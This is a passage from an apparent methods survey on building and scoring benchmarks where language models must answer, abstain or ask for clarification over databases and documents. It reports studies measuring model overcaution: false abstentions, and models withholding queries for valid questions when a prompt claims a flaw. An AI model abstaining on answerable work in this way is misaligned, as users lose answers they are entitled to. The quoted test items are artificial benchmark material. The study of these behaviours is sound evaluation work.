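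Checks 2 and 6 test ambiguity. For "List the students' email addresses", one reference query returns the personal addresses and the other returns the institutional ones. Check 2 runs both and drops the question if either result would pass as a correct answer to the other reading. Check 6 gives the other models the intended reading, and at least one of them must then reach the intended result. If a question passes both checks, its two readings lead to different answers and a clarification can settle which one the user wants, but a person still might not naturally read it both ways.

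Check 7 tests whether a question labelled unanswerable really can't be answered. The two models that did not write the question each try to write a query that answers it. An attempt counts only if it runs within three seconds, reads at least one table and returns at least one value. The same two models then vote on whether the attempt answers the question, without seeing why the question is supposed to be unanswerable. If they accept any attempt, the question is removed.

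This check removed 253 of the 2,698 questions that reached it. Each of the three models, working alone, would have missed 21% to 32% of the removals it could have made. Based on how much the models' removals overlapped, two models together would miss roughly one in seven answerable questions if they overlooked them independently. That would leave about 40 answerable questions among those that passed. Models often overlook the same questions, so the real number could be higher.

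The rules also favour keeping the "unanswerable" label. An attempt to answer the question with a query is rejected if the vote is tied, if there is any doubt about whether the query only approximates the request, or if the query returns no rows. The last rule can preserve a wrong label. For example, the teacher and student tables may have no direct link, but a query can still answer "Which teachers are also students here?" by matching personal email addresses. If no teacher is also a student, the correct query returns no rows, so the question stays labelled "unanswerable".

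Check 5 covers answerable questions written to depend on a background note. In nearly half of them, a model reached the right result without the note. Likewise, a question may still be answerable after a column that looks essential is deleted.

### Checks by people

The two experts who rated 130 of the ABISS questions for realism also checked the questions' labels. Sullutrone and colleagues report that the experts found the category correct in 90.8% of cases and agreed with the label on 39 of the 40 questions marked unanswerable. The experts found both readings natural in 84.3% of the ambiguous questions, and the reference query correct in 83.1% of the cases that had one.

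The unanswerable labels did best, which is a little surprising because they are the hardest to prove. One explanation is that many reference queries run without error but are still wrong. Another is that experts, like the models, can fail to think of a query that works, and then confirm the label. The experts also saw the assigned category and the explanation of what was missing, which may have swayed them. They worked together, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed. With only 40 questions, a result of 39 is also compatible with a true rate of about 87%.

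For *FREB-TQA*, Zhou and colleagues checked whether deleting the marked cells really removes the answer. Three linguistics students looked at 100 questions about Wikipedia tables, for which a language model had marked the relevant cells, and decided whether someone could still derive the correct answer without those cells. Their agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

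κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The same students reached 0.85 when sorting questions by whether they needed a calculation, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the lower figure. It seems to be hard to tell whether the rest of a table reveals an answer.

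Kappa is difficult to interpret alone because it depends on how common each verdict is. A kappa of 0.53 would mean that two students agreed about 77% of the time if they thought half of the deletions worked, but about 92% of the time if they thought 90% worked. A builder should therefore also publish the raw agreement and the share of deletions that worked.

The model results in *FREB-TQA* also suggest that, after Zhou and colleagues deleted the relevant cells, the remaining cells sometimes revealed the answer or at least made it easier to guess. GPT-3.5 still gave the original answer to 17% of the Wikipedia questions after the deletion, compared with 7% when it had no table and 42% when it had the whole table.

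Large collections of documents are harder to check than tables, because no list of columns summarises what they contain. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested question answering over 245 Korean policy reports with 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. For each unanswerable question, they recorded why it was unanswerable and how they had searched the reports. They state that these records support the label but don't prove that the question is unanswerable under every interpretation. One professor reviewed all 100 questions, so this study has no figure for agreement between reviewers either.

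A search note is still useful, because another person can repeat the search and look for what it missed. For "Which building does Professor Rossi teach in?", the builder might write that they searched the column names and text values of all four tables for buildings, rooms, addresses and campuses. The closest match might be Professor Rossi's department, which doesn't identify a building.

### Questions wrongly labelled answerable

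Labelling unanswerable questions as answerable also penalises good models. If 10 of 100 questions labelled answerable have no answer, a perfect model will abstain on those 10 and be marked down for 10 false abstentions.

Many builders take their answerable questions from Spider or BIRD and trust the reference queries, but three audits from 2026 found errors in a large share of those queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent that tested each reference query by running its own queries, and experts judged every case it flagged. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample by hand and built an automatic detector for the rest. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day manual correction of BIRD with individual annotation, cross-review and a final inspection.

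| Audit | What it covered | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider | 62.8% |
| Zhou, Colaco and colleagues | 200 random questions from BIRD's development set, by hand | 34% |
| Zhou, Colaco and colleagues | BIRD's whole development set, automatic estimate | about 37% |
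| Zhou, Colaco and colleagues | Spider's whole development set, automatic estimate | about 27% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD's development set, by hand | 412 of 1,534 questions, or 27% |

The rates differ partly because the audits define errors differently. Jin and Zhu, for example, count a question as faulty if it is ambiguous or leaves the output format unclear. None of these figures measures how often answerability labels are wrong, and that rate is probably much lower. In the *MCI-SQL* corrections, the largest group of faulty items needed only a new query, so those questions were already answerable.

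But some errors do affect the label. Jin and Zhu discuss a BIRD question about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. Unless another column leaves kindergarten out, no query can answer the question as worded, and a model is right to abstain. PremiseSQL's valid questions come from Spider and BIRD, partly from a filtered version of BIRD. Lin and colleagues could not get a reliable result from the reference queries for 74 of these 1,800 questions. Some of the false abstentions they report may therefore be sensible responses to bad questions.

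Another round of manual review doesn't necessarily remove the errors. The BIRD team released a corrected development set in November 2025 after a review by doctoral students and engineers, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou, Colaco and colleagues had found by hand.

The automatic detector relies largely on disagreement between models and the reference query. Four models from different companies each write a query, and if all four get the same result but the reference query gets another, the reference is suspect. If each model is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. On 298 hand-checked questions, the full system scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A plain majority vote scored 0.89, so a builder can get most of the benefit with a much simpler method.

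Agreement between models is much less useful for finding ambiguity. When models answered ABISS's ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, they mostly chose the same reading. On questions where at least five models showed a preference, Sullutrone and colleagues found that 94% of those models preferred the same reading. A benchmark builder who sees ten models agree could easily conclude, wrongly, that a question has only one meaning.

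An abstention with a specific reason may be a better clue. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used such abstentions to clean seven question sets for SeekBench, their benchmark for agents that search for information. They dropped a question if agents got full credit for a speculative answer while a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, abstained with a justified explanation. Their example is "Who developed the CPU?" An agent that answers "John von Neumann" matches the reference, but GPT-4.1-mini abstains with the explanation that the retrieved text mentions several people and doesn't identify a single developer.

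This screening costs little to run, but it gives one model a lot of influence over which questions are kept. If GPT-4.1-mini is too cautious, it will remove hard questions that do have answers, and the remaining set will favour models that are too cautious on the same questions. The screening also misses bad questions on which no agent happened to guess the reference answer. A benchmark that tests abstention has another reason to keep the questions that the screening would remove, because some of them could become good unanswerable items after a person has checked the explanation.

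### A checking procedure

A builder can combine these methods as follows.

1. Save exactly what the model will see for each item, including the data, the schema and any background notes.
2. For each unanswerable item, write down what is missing, where the search for it took place and what the closest match was. The search should cover values that a query can derive and links that run through other tables, as well as column names.
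3. Ask at least three models from different companies to answer each unanswerable item, leaving out the model that wrote it. Give them the same tools as the systems under test, and don't tell them the label. A person should read every plausible attempt, including those that return no rows.
4. Run the same models on the answerable items. Recheck an item if several models agree with each other but not with the reference, or if one of them abstains and names a specific gap.
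5. For each ambiguous item, write one query per reading and confirm that the results differ. Then ask a few people who haven't seen the queries what they think the question means.
6. Have two people label all the items independently, in mixed order and without seeing the intended labels. A third person settles disagreements, and anything that remains in dispute comes out of the benchmark.
7. Give a random sample of the finished items to someone who had no part in building them, and publish the error rate. If that person finds no errors in n items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so even 100 clean items leave room for 3%.
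8. After the first evaluation, recheck the items that the strongest models got wrong, together with a random selection of those they got right. Rechecking only the failures would gradually shift the labels towards those models' answers.

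## Balancing and pairing the questions

Even with correct labels, a benchmark can give a high score to a model that never looks at the data. The simplest way to get such a score is a constant strategy, which gives the same kind of response to every item, such as always abstaining. The score of a constant strategy depends on the mix of questions.

### What constant strategies earn

Let u be the share of unanswerable questions, and give one point for each correct response. A model that always abstains is right on the unanswerable questions and wrong on the rest, so it scores u. A model that never abstains gets nothing for the unanswerable questions. If it answers a share a of the others correctly, it scores a(1 − u). A model with the same accuracy that also abstains at exactly the right times scores u + a(1 − u). With a = 0.8, this gives:

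| Share unanswerable | Always abstains | Always answers | Abstains at the right times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

If every question is unanswerable, a model that always abstains scores the same as one that abstains only when it should. If only 10% are unanswerable, a model that never abstains loses only 10 points, so a developer can nearly ignore the problem. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, always abstaining and never abstaining both score at least 40 points lower than abstaining only when appropriate.

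An equal split of answerable and unanswerable questions still slightly favours abstention, because abstaining on an unanswerable question always earns the point, while attempting an answerable one sometimes fails. Always abstaining and always answering score the same when u = a/(1 + a), where u is the share of unanswerable questions and a is the model's accuracy on answerable ones. That share is 44% for a model with 80% accuracy but 20% for one with 25% accuracy, so no single mix is neutral for every model. Publishing separate scores for the answerable and unanswerable questions avoids this problem.

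The same arithmetic applies to a model that merely leans towards abstention. Suppose a change of prompt raises a model's abstention rate by 10 percentage points on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The model is no better at telling the two apart. If the extra abstentions on answerable questions fall at random, and the model would have answered those questions with 80% accuracy, its score rises by 8.2 points when 90% of the questions are unanswerable, rises by 1 point when half are, and falls by 6.2 points when 10% are.

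### Whether balance changes what a model does

Using equal numbers of valid and flawed questions doesn't stop a prompt from biasing a model towards abstention if the model gets each question in a separate request. The model can't observe the proportions, so its abstention rate on each kind of question will be the same whatever the mix. Balance does reveal the bias, and mostly prevents it from raising the model's score. Half of the questions in PremiseSQL are valid, but when Lin and colleagues told Qwen3.5-397B in the prompt that the question was flawed, it wrote a query for only 0.4% of the valid ones. Its abstention score on the flawed questions alone was 0.998 out of 1.

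The proportion of unanswerable questions can directly affect a model's behaviour when it sees several questions, for instance as worked examples in the prompt. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions with no examples, one answerable example, two answerable examples, and those two plus an unanswerable one. Adding the unanswerable example raised false abstention in 12 of the 13 models. Across all models, it removed 272 answers to answerable questions, three quarters of which had scored at least 0.5 on word overlap with the correct answer. It also led to a net reduction of 55 answers to unanswerable questions, most of which came from one model.

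The last step changed both the number of examples and their mix, so it does not isolate the effect of proportion. A third answerable example would have been the natural control. The effect may also depend on the task. *Query Carefully* reports that adding unanswerable examples to a text-to-SQL prompt for Llama 3.3 70B did not reduce performance on its development questions about a biomedical database.

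A model can also see the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions if one request contains a batch of them. To set the human baseline for SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed people all the questions about a paragraph together and told them to expect some of each kind. A system that receives one question at a time lacks that information, so its score is not quite comparable with the human score. Batches are particularly risky when a benchmark contains two versions of the same question, because a model that receives both in one request can compare them and see what is missing from one.

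Agents with a memory may carry information from one question to the next. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built memories from 200 practice questions, half of them unanswerable, and froze them for the test. On average across four kinds of memory and two datasets, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions rose by 11.3 percentage points, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by 2.1 points. For Qwen3-235B, the first rose by 2.9 points and the second fell by 2.5. A balanced memory can therefore still change performance on both kinds of question. Tan and colleagues did not vary the proportion of unanswerable questions, so their results don't show what effect an unbalanced memory would have. For a benchmark, the safest procedure is to clear or freeze an agent's memory between questions.

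The most direct evidence on proportions comes from training. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a study of personalised multimodal models, varied the ratio of answerable to unanswerable training examples from 1:0 to 1:1. With no unanswerable examples, the model almost never abstained. As their share grew, it abstained correctly more often but also missed more answers, and a fairly small share gave a better compromise than equal numbers. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) tested unanswerable shares from 10% to 30%, in two-point steps, for a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents, and got the best compromise at 22%.

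In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct responses. They made 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems unanswerable. When 10% of the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on a separate set of unanswerable problems rose from 1% to 81%, but the rate for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters rose only from 0% to 4%. Accuracy on ordinary maths problems usually fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by as much as 10 on one small set.

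Their reward gives one point for a correct answer or a correct abstention, so the comparison between always answering and always abstaining applies to training as well. If more than 20% of the training problems are unanswerable, a model that solves a quarter of the answerable ones would get more reward by always abstaining than by always answering. This may be one reason why equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions suit a test better than a training set. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on even a single example was enough to change when small reasoning models abstain.

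The proportion of unanswerable questions in a benchmark can also affect how developers tune their systems. Rajpurkar and colleagues evaluated systems that estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it was above a threshold. They chose each threshold to maximise the score on the development questions, about half of which were unanswerable, compared with a third of the training questions. This worked slightly better than using the model's most probable response, which they suggest may be because the proportions differed. A developer who tunes on a benchmark that is 90% unanswerable will get a lower threshold, and the system will then abstain too often for users who mostly ask answerable questions.

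### Matched pairs

Even with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the two groups can differ in other ways. The unanswerable questions might be longer, harder or about different subjects, and a model could respond to those differences. Using matched pairs removes most of them, because the two versions in each pair differ only in the change that removes the answer.

The question about the credits for the Databases course can be asked with and without the credits column. A model that abstains both times is probably too cautious, and one that gives a number both times hasn't checked the data. If the two questions came from different databases, the builder couldn't tell whether the model had responded to the missing column or to some other difference.

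Builders make the change in different places:

- Saadat, Sogir and colleagues (2024), in *When Not to Answer*, took 1,000 pairs from UMWP, a set of maths word problems. The unanswerable version alters the problem, for instance by leaving out a quantity. In one item, Paige has 43 maths problems and 12 science problems and finishes 44 of them at school. The question asks how many maths problems remain, but the text doesn't say how many of the 44 were maths.
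- PremiseSQL changes the question in most of its 1,800 pairs and withholds part of the schema in the rest.
- BBQ, a test of social bias that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the question and changes the passage. A short passage might mention a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a taxi with an app, and the question asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't settle this, so the right answer is "unknown". The fully specified version adds a sentence that does settle it.

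Matching on one feature doesn't remove every other cue, meaning anything apart from the question and data that a model could use to decide whether to abstain. BBQ's fully specified passages are longer than its underspecified ones, so length could reveal which is which. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested for such cues when they looked for a signal of unanswerability in the internal activations of language models. They scored each signal by the chance that a random unanswerable question gets a higher value than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After they matched maths problems for length, length alone scored 0.500 and their signal still scored 0.799. In another check, the signal scored 0.96 at separating impossible from possible problems but only 0.61 at separating hard from easy ones, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the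 result.

Du and Hu also made 800 looser pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same passage. These pairs control for the passage but not for the wording of the question. They are useful when the unanswerable questions arose naturally and have no edited counterpart.

### Scoring a pair as one unit

If a benchmark averages the scores of individual questions, a model that always abstains still scores 50% on matched pairs. A stricter rule gives a point only if the model abstains on the unanswerable version and answers the other one correctly. A model that always abstains or always answers then scores zero. The table again assumes 80% accuracy on answerable questions and treats the two responses in a pair as independent.

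| Behaviour | Average over questions | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers | 40% | 0% |
| Abstains at random half the time | 45% | 20% |
| Abstains on 80% of unanswerable and 20% of answerable questions | 72% | 51% |
| Abstains at exactly the right times | 90% | 80% |

A model that abstains at random with probability p, regardless of the question, still gets a share p(1 − p)a of the pairs right, which is at most a/4.

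Published scores for the two halves put limits on the pair score. If a model is right on a share x of the unanswerable versions and y of the answerable ones, the share of pairs it gets fully right lies between x + y − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of x and y. The table gives these limits for three models that Lin and colleagues tested after telling them in the prompt that the question might contain errors. In the table, a model is right on an unanswerable version if it recognises the flaw, and on an answerable version if it judges the question valid.

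| Model | Flaw recognised | Original judged valid | Possible pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.8% | 43.7% | 33.5–43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 70.6% | 99.0% | 69.6–70.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 68.3% | 77.2% | 45.5–68.3% |

With this prompt, DeepSeek recognised more flaws than any other model, but its pair score must be well below Gemini's. Requiring a correct query for the original question would lower all three, because on average across the study's 16 models, only 72% of the queries written for valid questions with this prompt returned the right result.

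Overall accuracy gives wider limits on the pair score. Saadat and colleagues report that GPT-4o, with their basic prompt, answered 97.7% of the 2,000 questions (1,000 pairs) correctly. The 46 errors could fall in as few as 23 pairs or as many as 46, so the pair score is between 95.4% and 97.7%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy of 70% means 600 errors and a pair score between 40% and 70%, a range wide enough to make counting the pairs directly worthwhile.

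The pair score can hide why a model failed, so a builder should also publish how many pairs the model failed by abstaining on both versions, by answering both, by abstaining only on the answerable version, and by abstaining correctly but answering the other version wrongly. The first two counts show whether the model tends to abstain too often or too rarely. The last reflects its skill at arithmetic or SQL more than its ability to abstain.

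### How existing tests are composed

The share of unanswerable questions varies widely between tests, partly because their builders had different aims. *TableQA* (2020) is a Chinese text-to-SQL set in which over 5,500 of 64,891 questions are unanswerable. The physicians who wrote the radiology questions in Sinha and McDonald's study saw only the reason for each scan, not the report, so a quarter of their questions had no answer. The table compares these proportions with those of tests designed to measure abstention or limits on what the data support.

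| Test | Questions | Unanswerable | Ambiguous or needing a qualified answer | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, test questions | 8,862 | 49% | none | 51% |
| PremiseSQL | 3,600 | 50%, including ambiguous questions | included at left | 50% |
| Pairs used by Saadat and colleagues | 2,000 | 50% | included at left | 50% |
| ABISS, BIRD databases | 2,871 | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| ABISS, Spider databases | 2,984 | 38% | 52% | 9% |
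| Radiology questions used by Sinha and McDonald | 614 | 25% | none | 75% |
| Korean policy questions by Khoeurn and colleagues | 100 | 10% | none | 90% |
| *TableQA* | 64,891 | about 8.5% | none | about 91.5% |
| CivicBench | 400 | 6% | 64% | 30% |

On SQuAD 2.0, a system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100, equal to the percentage of questions that are unanswerable. The best system in the original study scored 66.3, which is closer to the always-abstain score than to the human score of 89.5.

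ABISS has the opposite imbalance, with only 9% of its questions answerable. If the only task were to detect whether something was wrong with a question, a model that always said yes would be right about 90% of the time. This strategy would do much worse on the full evaluation, which also requires clarifying questions and explanations of what is missing. The 9% slightly understates the answerable share because Sullutrone and colleagues count the two readings of an ambiguous question as two questions. Counting each ambiguous question once would raise the share to about 13%. Still, each dataset has only about 270 answerable questions spread over 11 databases, so ABISS provides little evidence about unnecessary clarification on any single database.

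An uneven mix is less of a problem if a study publishes a score for each kind of question. Readers can then reweight the scores to match the mix of questions that real users ask. However, reweighting can't make up for having too few questions of one kind.

### The cost of having few items

Khoeurn and colleagues acknowledge that their 10 unanswerable questions are a small sample. Suppose a system abstains correctly on all 10. Its true rate could still be well below 100%, because a system with a true rate of p gets 10 out of 10 with probability p¹⁰. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p for which this probability is 2.5%:

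p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

So a system that wrongly answers almost a third of such questions could still get a perfect result by chance. The lower end of the interval would be 86% for a perfect result on CivicBench's 24 refusal tasks and 96% for one on 100 questions.

Small groups make comparisons between systems even less certain. Suppose another system gets 7 of the same 10 questions right. The two systems differ on three questions, all in favour of the first. If they were equally good and each difference were a coin toss, all three differences would favour the same system a quarter of the time.

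The larger group, the answerable questions, doesn't have this problem. Khoeurn and colleagues found that a simple system that retrieves passages and then answers abstained on about a fifth of them. If that means 18 of 90, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 30%, which is enough to conclude that false abstention is common.

Precision is a separate reason to use similar numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If a builder wants the average of the two abstention scores and both are about equally variable, a set with a share u of unanswerable questions needs 1/(4u(1 − u)) times as many questions as a balanced set for the same precision. At 10% unanswerable, a set needs about 278 questions to match the precision of a balanced set of 100.

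Running the same 10 questions three times shows how much a system's responses vary, but it does not produce 30 independent observations or show how the system would do on other questions. Reworded versions of one question are not independent either. CivicBench's 400 tasks come from 316 distinct specifications, and Wu and colleagues keep all versions of a specification together when they estimate uncertainty. The two items in a matched pair should also stay together in these estimates.

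### Looking for cues inside the items

Balancing the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions stops a model from scoring well by always answering or always abstaining, but a model can still score well by using cues that reveal which questions are answerable. A question-only baseline tests for cues in the question text by guessing whether each item is answerable without seeing the data. The builder can train a simple word-based classifier on some of the questions and test it on the rest, or give a language model a few labelled examples. The builder should compare the baseline's accuracy with the share of the larger group, since guessing "answerable" every time is right 90% of the time if 90% of the questions are answerable.

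A predictor's expected accuracy on matched pairs depends on how the builder made them. If the question stays the same and a column is removed, a question-only predictor gives both versions the same label and gets exactly half right. If the question changes and the data stay the same, a question-only predictor can do better, but a data-only predictor gets exactly half right. When splitting the questions for training and testing, the builder has to keep both versions of a pair in the same part. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise a question from training and repeat the label of the other version.

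A builder can make both predictors useless with a set of four items. Suppose one copy of the Courses table has a column for credits but none for rooms, and another has rooms but no credits. Asking two separate questions of each copy, one about the credits for the Databases course and one about its room, gives two answerable and two unanswerable items. Neither the question alone nor the table alone is enough to tell which items are answerable. A model can still succeed by checking whether a word in the question matches a column name, so the builder should also test a predictor that does only this. If that predictor works too well, renaming some columns in the answerable items would help, for example from "credits" to "study_points".

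Rajpurkar and colleagues note that 65% of the unanswerable questions in an earlier reading-comprehension set had no candidate answer of the right type, so a system could reject them without understanding the question. To avoid this, SQuAD 2.0 required a plausible wrong answer in every paragraph. The equivalent check for a table would be whether it has any column of the right type, such as dates for a "when" question.

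A cue matters more if a model can earn points by using it. CivicBench's wording reveals every label, so in a test that rewarded plain abstention, a model could have used the wording to earn every point for the unanswerable questions. To measure how many points a system could earn on CivicBench without evidence, Wu and colleagues scored five strategies that never open the city records.

| Strategy without data | Score out of 1 |
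|---|---|
| Filling the response with likely keywords | 0.089 |
| Always refusing | 0.098 |
| Giving the most common form of answer | 0.099 |
| Always returning an empty result | 0.118 |
| Giving a stock answer based on the public task description | 0.172 |

These scores are low because most of the credit depends on computed values, so a bare refusal earns little. Even so, four of the nine models that Wu and colleagues tested with the ordinary agent set-up scored below the stock answer: GLM-5.2 (0.164), GPT-5.4-nano (0.137), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (0.109) and Gemini-3.5-flash-lite (0.097). Three of these four failed to complete many tasks, which then counted as zero, but GPT-5.4-nano completed over 99% of its tasks.

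## Wording the instructions without giving the answer away

A benchmark builder who removes every cue from the questions and data can still leave one in the instructions. A model may treat an answer as required, even for an unanswerable question, if the prompt never mentions abstention, and it may abstain without finding a flaw if the prompt includes a warning about flaws. PremiseSQL provides a good measure of the effect of wording because Lin and colleagues tested 16 models on the same 3,600 questions, half of them flawed, with three different prompts.

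### One set of questions, three prompts

Each prompt contains the schema, the question and a form for the reply. Lin and colleagues call the three prompts Base, Implicit and Explicit:

- Base asks for SQL that answers the question. The form has a field for the query, which the model may leave empty, and a field for its reason.
- Implicit adds "The question may contain errors. You must assess its validity before answering." The form gains a true-or-false field for whether the question is valid.
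- Explicit contains the claim that the question "is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises", and asks the model to examine its assumptions and explain the problem. The claim is true of the 1,800 flawed questions and false of the 1,800 originals.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses to the flawed questions. The table gives averages over the 16 models. The abstention score runs from 0 to 1, with half credit for a partial abstention.

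| Result | Base | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: model recognised a flaw | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Flawed questions: model named the right kind of flaw | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Flawed questions: abstention score | 0.177 | 0.635 | 0.936 |
| Originals: model wrote a query | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Originals: model judged the question valid | no such field | 82.6% | 32.1% |

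Without a warning, the models missed about two thirds of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but still missed just over half. The mild warning more than doubled the recognition rate, while the share of sound original questions for which the models wrote queries fell by about 8 percentage points. The false claim of a flaw raised recognition by another 26 points, but the models then wrote queries for only about half of the sound questions.

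The Explicit prompt hurt performance almost entirely because the models withheld queries. The queries they did write were no worse, with 76% correct under Explicit and 72% under each of the other two prompts.

Some of the extra recognition under Explicit was probably just agreement with the prompt. Of the questions that models called invalid, 80% were flawed under Implicit but only 59% under Explicit, and a model that called every question invalid would get 50%. When models recognised a flaw, they also named the right kind less often, falling from about 97% of the time under Base to 92% under Implicit and 85% under Explicit. A model told that "How many credits is the Databases course worth?" contains a mistake can always find something to object to, for example that two courses might have the same name.

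The kinds of failure also changed. Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 failed responses to flawed questions. Under Base, 81% of the failures involved an unsupported assumption, such as an invented threshold, and only about 1% involved a misreading of the supplied context, such as treating a few sample rows as the whole table. Under Explicit, the shares were 31% and 58%, respectively.

Individual models reacted very differently to the same words:

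| Model | Flaws recognised: Base / Implicit / Explicit | Queries written for originals: Base / Implicit / Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% / 70.6% / 92.3% | 100% / 99.5% / 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% / 67.3% / 85.3% | 98.4% / 96.9% / 78.8% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 14.7% / 58.6% / 96.0% | 99.8% / 98.7% / 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% / 70.2% / 98.1% | 99.9% / 89.2% / 21.9% |
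| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% / 72.3% / 96.8% | 99.2% / 73.7% / 0.4% |

Under the Explicit prompt, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recognised similar shares of the flaws, but Qwen almost entirely stopped writing queries while Gemini kept writing them. Gemini also judged 70.4% of the original questions valid, despite the prompt's claim that they were flawed. LLaMA 4 Maverick looks even steadier by query counts alone, but it judged only 36.3% of the original questions valid. It mostly accepted the prompt's claim and wrote a query anyway.

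The ranking of models also depends on the prompt. GPT-6.1-Sol's flaw recognition rate was 15.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's under the Base prompt. The two did not differ significantly under Implicit, and GPT-5.4 was 5 points ahead under Explicit. A claim that one model notices flaws better than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

### Flaws that models miss even after a warning

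The Implicit prompt helped far more with some flaws than with others. The table shows the share of each type of flaw that models recognised under that prompt, with examples from the university database.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | Which single enrolment dates from both 2019 and 2023? | 97.2% |
| Contradiction between question and schema | List the administrative staff in the engineering department | 92.3% |
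| Inexpressible in SQL | How many students will enrol next year? | 90.0% |
| External knowledge required | Which students scored above the national average? | 86.1% |
| Semantic gap | Who are the most promising students? | 75.7% |
| Missing constraint | Which students scored above the threshold? | 61.1% |
| Missing schema premise | How many credits is the Databases course worth? (credits column withheld) | 58.6% |
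| Ambiguity | List the students' email addresses | 24.2% |
| Unclear intent | Tell me about the grades in the Databases course | 19.3% |

Ambiguous questions and questions with unclear intent may be hard partly because a model can produce a reasonable query without detecting that another reading exists. The labels for these questions are also easier to dispute. Sullutrone and colleagues found that models mostly give an ambiguous question the same reading. If people do too, answering it is a smaller mistake than inventing data about administrative staff.

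The gap between 92.3% and 58.6% for the two kinds of missing data is harder to explain, because a model that sees only the finished item can't tell which kind it is. Perhaps GPT-5.1, which rewrote the questions in the first group, tended to ask for things that were obviously missing, while the questions in the second group kept their natural wording. Some of the labels in the second group may also be wrong. Either way, the 92.3% probably overstates how well models would notice a missing column in ordinary use.

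### The reply form is part of the wording

The step from Base to Implicit changes both the sentence warning about errors and the field for validity. A model that has to fill in "valid: true or false" must consider whether the question is valid, even without a warning. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise from 31.9% to 67.2% came from the warning.

When a model marked a flawed question as invalid, it abstained completely 94% of the time, and when it marked one as valid, it almost always wrote a query. But this doesn't show whether the field influenced the decision or only recorded it. A builder could help settle this by running two more prompts, one with the field but no warning and one with the warning but no field, on a few hundred matched pairs.

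The step from Implicit to Explicit has a similar problem. The Explicit prompt omits the line "Generate SQL to answer the question", so a model that returned only an explanation was arguably following the prompt. This may explain some of the missing queries, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in validity judgments from 82.6% to 32.1%, because the validity field was still there.

Even the Base prompt contains a hint that models can abstain, since its form allows an empty query, but few models left the query empty. Qwen3.5-397B recognised 31.5% of the flaws under Base, but its abstention score was only 0.054. It typically described the problem in the reason field and supplied a query anyway. A grader that looked only at the queries would conclude that the model had noticed almost none of the flaws.

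### From permission to pressure

Other studies used instructions that range from simple permission to a threat. The mildest is in *HCT-QA* by Ahmad, Naeem and colleagues (2025), a benchmark of 77,582 questions about tables with complex layouts, such as those in census reports. They used the same prompt for every question, telling the model to use only information from the table and allowing it to refuse if it considered the question unanswerable.

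Every item carried the same permission to abstain, so the permission did not indicate whether a particular question was answerable. However, the benchmark was designed to test reading of complicated tables, and reviewers removed nonsensical model-written questions and rewrote ambiguous ones, so abstaining should almost never be correct. The permission can therefore reveal whether a model abstains when it should answer, but not whether it notices missing data. Giving every item the same permission would also work well in a set that included unanswerable questions.

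*Query Carefully* tested giving the model permission to decline, together with worked examples. Its 80 unanswerable questions concern a database of cancer biomarkers and fall into eight categories of ten. The prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B rules for when to reply "unanswerable question". If the model returned neither a query nor that phrase, the system asked again for one or the other. The figures below are averages over the categories, except the last, which is the best result overall.

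| Instructions | Unanswerable questions detected |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 35% |
| Rules and unanswerable examples | 43% |
| Rules and answerable examples | 49% |
| Rules and both kinds of example | close to 80% |

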